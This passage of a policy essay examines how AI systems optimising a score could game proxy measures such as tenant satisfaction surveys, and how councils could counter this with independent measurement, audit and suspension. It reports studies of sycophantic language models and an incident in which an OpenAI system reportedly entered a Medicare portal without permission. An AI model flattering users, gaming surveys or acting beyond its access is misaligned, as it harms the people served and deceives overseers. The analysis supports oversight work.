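| Weak | It stays below its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The benign case is when the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has an unrelated variance of 0.5. About two-thirds of a very high score then comes from the goal, however high the score gets. Choosing a top-scoring option therefore still helps people, although the score is little help in picking the best of them.

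Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case has rare but enormous errors that tend to occur where the real goal is low. With one choice of parameters, doubling the threshold cuts the average value of the goal to about a quarter. Making enormous errors rarer makes the goal fall faster in this example, whereas it reduced the damage in earlier work that assumed errors were unrelated to the goal. An auditor therefore can't judge the danger from the size of the errors alone.

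Sampling errors in a large, honest survey are roughly normal, so using such a survey to compare a few policies is probably harmless. A trick that raises reported satisfaction by several points without helping anyone is more like a rare, enormous error. Suppose one possible policy in 1,000 contains such a trick. A search through 20 policies has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, but a search through 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. This is one reason a more capable system can do worse by the people it serves. Nobody knows how common such tricks are in real policies, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how often extreme errors occur in real measures.

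### Is a floor safer than an objective?

These results concern systems that maximize a score. A system with a floor of 5 has no reason to raise a group's score above 5, but it will still reach 5 in whatever way uses the fewest resources.

Suppose a group reports a score of 4.6, which is 0.4 points too low. Real improvements, such as repairs and lower rents, reduce output by 10 units per point, so closing the gap this way would take 4 units. Raising only the reported score takes 2 units per point, or 0.8 in total. The system might send a friendly message just before the questionnaire, or move unhappy tenants into a different group. A system that learns by trial and error can arrive at these methods without being programmed to use them, because it keeps whatever raised the score with the least loss of output.

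Gaming the score saves 3.2 units. As with a vendor skipping safety tests, this is worthwhile unless the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least 3.2. A penalty of 8 units would deter it if the chance of detection was 40 per cent, but a penalty of 4 units would require a chance of 80 per cent.

Suppose the council had instead made satisfaction the objective and rewarded the system with 5 units per point. The system would never spend 10 units on a real point, but it would spend 2 on a false one, and it would keep adding false points until reported satisfaction reached 10. It would falsify 5.4 points in total, compared with 0.4 under the floor. The floor therefore reduces the distortion, though a smaller distortion is harder to notice.

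The floor doesn't reduce the pressure for more output. The system could let real satisfaction fall from 4.6 to 3.6, which saves 10 units if the cost per point is the same in both directions, and then shift the reading by 1.4 points. This saves 11.2 units compared with honest improvement. A fixed penalty with an expected cost of 4 would deter the smaller fraud but leave the larger one profitable. The expected penalty therefore has to increase by at least 8 units for each point of difference between the reported and true scores.

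In the equations for a floor, a group's score is a fact that the system can't tamper with. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, argue that a realistic model has to include any restriction on a system as part of the world the system acts in. A powerful system might then get around the restriction by acting through people, building other tools or doing something nobody foresaw. They are writing about human extinction, and take no position on whether extreme optimisation would cause it. But the point also applies to a housing survey, because tenants fill in the questionnaire and the housing system can influence them.

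### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a poor proxy for well-being with a better one. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the site's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", citing research which found that contact with friends is better for people than passively reading or watching. He expected people to spend less time on the site.

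The company had to turn this phrase into a number. According to internal documents reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. Long comments may be a sign that friends are close, but strangers also write them when they argue. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change rewarded attacks on opponents. One Polish party's team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

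This is fairly good evidence that people adapted to the measure, but the evidence of harm is weaker. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate. When researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months during the 2020 American election, those users saw less political news, but their opinions did not measurably change. In another experiment, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in late 2018, and those people became slightly happier. This suggests the new feed had not made the site good for its users, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else about Facebook.

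Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system scored on revenue and engagement quality, such as "meaningful interactions." This score is better than revenue alone, but it still leaves out diversity and community well-being.

### Targets in the English health service

People gamed public-service targets long before they could delegate the work to AI. In the early 2000s, English family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. Some surgeries met it by refusing to book appointments further ahead, so a patient who wanted to come the following week had to ring again. In 2005 a voter described this to Prime Minister Tony Blair on television, and he appeared not to have known about it.

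Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported that some services recorded many responses just under eight minutes and far fewer just over, which suggested that someone had altered the times. Looking for a similar cluster would be less useful for a welfare floor of 5. Even if no one altered the scores, a system that maximises output would leave many groups at almost exactly 5, because raising their welfare further would reduce output.

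A target can still help people even if it is gamed. English emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours, and they admitted many people in the last few minutes before the deadline. But the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that the target shortened waits and reduced deaths among the patients it affected. Any floor can be gamed, so a council should compare having a floor that its system might game with having no floor.

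### Flattery

An AI system that talks to people can improve its ratings by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 online posts in which the writer described a conflict and readers decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 language models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

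The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers about 9 per cent higher and trusted it more. A developer that trains a model on such ratings will reward flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it.

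*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked for effects over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or didn't use a chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt that the chatbot understood them better. But they didn't feel that other people understood them any better, and they rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

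The difference in social satisfaction is small and self-reported. Ruan and colleagues also note that the main comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so the study is better evidence about flattery than about chatbots in general. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in the time people spent with others. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed people twice, links sustained AI companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being. With survey data, it is hard to rule out that the people who turned to chatbots already had shrinking social lives.

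Most participants chose flattery, but their choice may not show that it was good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that choices are weaker evidence of welfare when a system helps to shape the preferences behind them. The participants probably did know which conversation they liked best, but the conversations were short and gave them no way to learn how three weeks of flattery would affect their friendships. A housing office that judged its assistant by tenants' ratings could also mistake approval for benefit, because the assistant could earn high ratings by agreeing with every complaint without repairing anything.

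### Safeguards and their costs

Ruan accepts that people will game measures of flourishing if institutions use them as targets without safeguards. Ruan's recommended safeguards include independent and rotating indicators, tests of cause and effect, audits that try to break the measure, and protection for evidence in people's own words. Ruan says these can reduce gaming but not eliminate it, and that nobody should use the measure as an AI system's only reward.

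The most direct check is a survey that neither the vendor nor the office controls. Suppose the office's reading and an outside survey each use 400 answers from the group. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the council has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 points, so a penalty of 4 units would just deter the smaller fraud. At £20 an answer, the outside survey would cost £8,000. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points as reliably would take sixteen times as many answers in both surveys, so small distortions will often go undetected. The usual statistical test would also flag an honest operator about one time in twenty, so a gap should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

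An outside survey can't detect a trick that changes tenants' answers to every survey. If tenants believe that low scores will cost their estate money, they may say in both surveys that they are satisfied. Other indicators, such as school absences or visits to food banks, could reveal the problem, and the council could keep them secret so that the operator can't target them. But secrecy weakens accountability, because an operator can't answer a charge based on evidence it hasn't seen. The council's decisions can also give the indicators away. If it rejects several policies that increased school absences, the system can learn to keep absences down.

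Rotation gives the council much of the benefit of secrecy while keeping the rules public. The council could publish twelve indicators and draw three by lot after each year ends. To be sure of passing without real improvement, an operator would have to game all twelve, which would cost 9.6 units at 0.8 each, compared with 4 for real improvement. The calculation assumes that each indicator needs its own trick and that real improvement raises all twelve. Rotation also makes years harder to compare, unless the council pays to collect all twelve indicators every year.

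Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal. Averaging four measures with independent errors of equal size halves the typical error. Averaging helps much less if one trick, such as a friendly message, shifts all four.

Tests of cause and effect can catch some of these tricks. The council could question a random half of tenants before the system's message and the rest after it. If those questioned afterwards are more satisfied, the message probably caused the difference. Testing the repairs themselves does more harm, because some tenants have to wait. If 700 tenants wait six months for repairs that would raise their satisfaction by 0.4 points, they lose 140 WELLBYs, which the Treasury values at £1.8 million. If the council can't repair every home at once anyway, it can choose the order at random and learn the same thing without adding to the delay.

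Ruan also recommends checking fast indicators against slower, more detailed ones. A council might watch rent arrears every week but check each year whether tenants with lower arrears are better off. Until the yearly result arrives, the council won't know whether the weekly figure has become misleading.

Complaints in people's own words can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, including pressure to give high ratings. Someone has to read them, though, and people who write confidently will complain more than people who don't. The office also shouldn't reward a fall in complaints, because the easiest way to get one is to make complaining harder. If an AI system sorts the complaints, it should not be the system people are complaining about.

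Before the system starts work, the council could pay a small team to try to raise the survey score without helping any tenants. The team will miss some tricks that the system later finds, but the council can block the ones the team finds and learn roughly how easy the survey is to game. If the team can add 0.4 points in a week by changing the date of the questionnaire, the council should fix the survey before it relies on the floor.

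## Enforcing the constraint through independent measurement, audit and suspension

A survey that is hard to game protects people only if someone acts on a bad result. The council with three groups of tenants and a floor of 5 has to decide who runs the survey, who investigates a low score and who may stop the system. It also has to plan how to house people while the system is stopped and how to compensate those the system harmed.

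### Who measures, who audits and who suspends

Measurement, audit and suspension are safer when separate bodies handle them. A statistical office outside the council's control collects and publishes the scores. An auditor with access to the system's records then finds out why a score is low, since either a bad policy or a factory closure could be the cause. An ombudsman decides whether to suspend the system, and the council sets the terms on which it may resume. A tribunal hears appeals from the operator and from tenants who think the ombudsman should have acted.

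If the statisticians could also suspend the system, the vendor would have a strong reason to press them for a better number. If the ombudsman ran the survey, the vendor could accuse her of choosing questions to justify a suspension she already wanted. Delaware's draft law is open to both kinds of problem, because the official who could suspend an AI-run company also promotes the scheme.

### What should trigger action

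Suppose the statistical office collects 400 answers from each group every three months. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, each group's average reading has a standard error of 0.1. A system that maximises output will keep some groups at almost exactly 5, so about half of those groups' readings will fall below 5 by chance. A council that suspended the system after any reading below 5 would repeatedly suspend it even though it met the floor.

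A threshold of 4.8 is better. A group whose true score is 5 will fall below it in about 2.3 per cent of readings. But three groups measured four times a year give twelve readings, so if all three are at 5, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 24 per cent. Requiring two low readings in a row cuts this to less than 1 per cent. If a group's true score falls to 4.6, two readings in a row will still be below 4.8 more than 95 per cent of the time.

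The second reading takes another three months, so the first one should already have some effect. It could start the audit and limit any new policy to a tenth of cases.

This rule favours the operator, because a group stuck at a true score of 4.8 has only an even chance of triggering a suspension within a year. The council could protect that group by raising the system's target to 5.2 and the threshold to 5. In the earlier example, raising the floor by 0.1 reduced output by about 0.45 units, so this change would reduce it by about 0.9 units.

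Some events should trigger an investigation without any survey, because they can occur without changing anyone's life satisfaction. These include a tribunal ruling against the system's method, an operator's refusal to hand over records, and any action by the system outside its permissions.

### Keeping services running and compensating people

The office can keep operating during a suspension. The ombudsman could first order a return to the last version that passed its audit. If that version has the same fault, the office could use a simple written rule instead, with staff deciding urgent cases. Existing tenants keep their homes and payments throughout. All of this depends on the office having enough trained staff, which it can check with drills.

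The WELLBY gives a rough estimate of the compensation owed. If 2,000 tenants spent six months 0.4 points below the floor, they lost 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million at the Treasury's valuation, or £2,600 each. But if tenants knew they would receive £2,600 for a low score, they would have a reason to report one. The survey should therefore only trigger the inquiry, and the auditor's findings about what the system did should determine who gets paid.

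An equal payment would also be far too small for a family that lost its home. The office should reopen the cases that the fault affected and pay for individual losses without waiting for people to claim. The contract could require the vendor to deposit money for these payments in advance.

### Central banks and statistical offices

Governments already delegate power subject to published targets. The Bank of England sets interest rates, but the Chancellor sets its 2 per cent inflation target and the Office for National Statistics measures inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining the miss and what the Bank will do about it. A council could copy this arrangement. Elected politicians would set the target, someone else would measure the result, and a miss larger than a margin set in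 advance would require an explanation.

The comparison is weaker on consequences. When British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, the Governor wrote the required letters and kept his job. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law went further by letting the government dismiss the governor for missing the target, but he also kept his job when inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s. Leniency may have been right in Britain, where much of the inflation came from energy prices that the Bank couldn't control. For an AI system, the letter would have to come from a person who runs the system and could lose their job.

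A central bank also can't easily lower measured inflation without lowering actual inflation, whereas a housing system may talk every week to the people who answer the survey and could influence their answers. But the council, unlike a finance minister, can go back to last year's housing rules while it investigates.

Statistical offices are a good model for the survey but not for the whole sequence, because they publish figures and don't question anyone about them. National surveys also reach too few people in each area for this purpose. Britain's 300,000 respondents a year average fewer than a thousand per council area, and only some of those are tenants.

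Statistical offices can also lose their independence. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. Greek prosecutors spent years pursuing the statistician Andreas Georgiou after his office reported a larger deficit for 2009 than the country had admitted, although the EU's statistical office accepted his figures. The person who runs the tenants' survey therefore needs a fixed term, a budget set several years ahead, and protection from dismissal by anyone whose performance the survey measures.

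### What the law provides in late 2026

Four recent measures cover parts of this sequence. None of them measures how well people's lives are going.

| Measure | Forum | What it can learn | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers to questions, results of its own tests | Corrective steps, removal from the EU market, fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher |
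| Illinois SB 315 | The state's Attorney General and emergency agency | Redacted yearly audits, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Details about auditors, complaints against them | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | A committee of each company's board | Reports from internal teams and an outside auditor | Changes inside the company |

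The Commission has the strongest powers, which it gained over general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand information from developers (Article 91), test models itself (Article 92), and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93). It may also interview a company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

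The European Commission sent its first requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. More than 30 companies had to explain why their summaries of training data were missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and what each company had changed.

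The main weakness, raised in an open letter that Uuk summarises, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Enforcement may also come too late to do much for a tenant. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

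The EU's closest equivalent to a welfare check is the fundamental rights impact assessment. From December 2027, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system would affect people's rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. They must consider who might be harmed, but the assessment doesn't require them to maintain any set level of well-being.

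According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before the state sees it.

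The audit mostly checks whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. The harms that count are "catastrophic risks", which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model could make millions of people slightly more miserable without meeting this definition.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million would at best deter violations that save a developer less than that. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in the EU. The Illinois act also gives the state no power to suspend a model, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

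California's law regulates the auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report misconduct. These rules usefully make auditors accountable to a forum, but the summary lists no duty on AI companies to hire an auditor.

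The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Until then, a company that finds a serious fault has to explain it only to its own directors.

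### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these arrangements work when something goes wrong. At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI system researching medical spending accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, without permission and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the system had reached patients' records.

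The dates come from government documents described in ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the Australian Computer Society.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The system enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
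| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He promised immediate notice in future and a review of earlier tests back to November 2025. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the access without the company's email.

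That admission was probably the hearing's most valuable result, because it shows that the committee depended on OpenAI for its information. The committee got an explanation and could judge it, and its chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The consequences so far seem mainly political. The government set up a taskforce and began reviewing whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

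In this case, the enforcement sequence failed before anyone could consider a penalty, because no Australian body was monitoring what OpenAI's system did. Australia had no direct way to stop a system running on an American company's computers, so it suspended only its own portal. A welfare floor would not have helped either, because the access did not affect anyone's reported satisfaction.

Mandatory reporting, which the government is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome, would address only part of the delay. If companies had to report an incident within 72 hours of finding it, OpenAI's notice would have arrived 26 days earlier, assuming it first knew on 12 August. The other 54 days passed before the company had recorded the incident, so Australia would also need a rule on how often developers must check their systems' records.

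The American measures would probably have made little difference. Illinois has a 72-hour rule, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The White House accord asks companies to make sure their models don't enter technical systems in unintended ways, but the published text doesn't require them to tell the victim.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays her?

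An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so it can replace a strict one.

The best remedy is to change who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment with 473 factories published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

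Illinois could do something similar without a new tax, because it already charges developers fees to cover the cost of running the act and could use them to pay auditors. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditing organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing would help remove the worst auditors, but developers would still choose among the rest.

The Indian result may not transfer fully to AI. A second team can repeat a chimney measurement, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate. Auditors also depend on the developer for access and computing power. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the Australian one, while AP reports that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 staff. No outside auditor could repeat a review of that size,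 but one could recheck a random sample if the law required the company to keep its records in a form auditors could search.

### When suspension costs too much

Suppose a faulty housing system does £1 million of harm a month, but switching it off would cause £6 million of harm through delays. An ombudsman who cares about tenants would leave it running. The vendor knows this, so the threat of suspension gives it no reason to fix the fault.

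The threat of suspension is more believable when the suspension can be small. If the ombudsman can put one group of tenants back on last year's rules, at a cost of £300,000 a month, she has good reason to do it. The contract could also require the vendor's deposit to cover that cost. But a narrow suspension works only if the fault is limited to the tenants it covers, and a fault in the underlying model could affect every group at once.

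Having a plan also doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators prepared ways to close large banks safely, but when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using their plan. Backing down in this way would be harder if the restriction started automatically unless the ombudsman published reasons to stop it. False alarms would also do more harm under such a rule, which is another reason to require two low readings before a full suspension.

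The EU faces this problem on a larger scale. Removing a popular model from the market would disrupt many European businesses and probably provoke the United States. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaigners told the Commission to use its penalties early, which makes sense because a regulator that has already imposed moderate penalties is more believable when it threatens a severe one.

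### When the state operates the system

A government may be strict with companies and lenient with itself. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the Medicare case, the government was the victim, but its officials also wanted to control the news. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. He may have worried that other services had the same weakness, but the public still had no way to ask about the breach.

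One reply is that some state bodies can check others. Australia's national audit office audited Services Australia's handling of personal information and found that the agency processed only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The documents about the Medicare portal became public because a senator asked for them. But the audit office could only recommend improvements, and Services Australia had still not fully carried out the Robodebt commission's recommendations on data matching.

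The law could provide that any refusal the system issues during a suspension has no legal effect, and let any tenant rely on this in court. This would be more effective than larger fines, since a fine on a public agency mostly moves public money from one account to another. Enforcement would also no longer depend on one part of the government choosing to confront another. Robodebt's averaging, for example, ended only after a claimant brought a test case.

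A government that also ignored its courts could keep the system running, unless the office still needed officials who might refuse to carry out its decisions.
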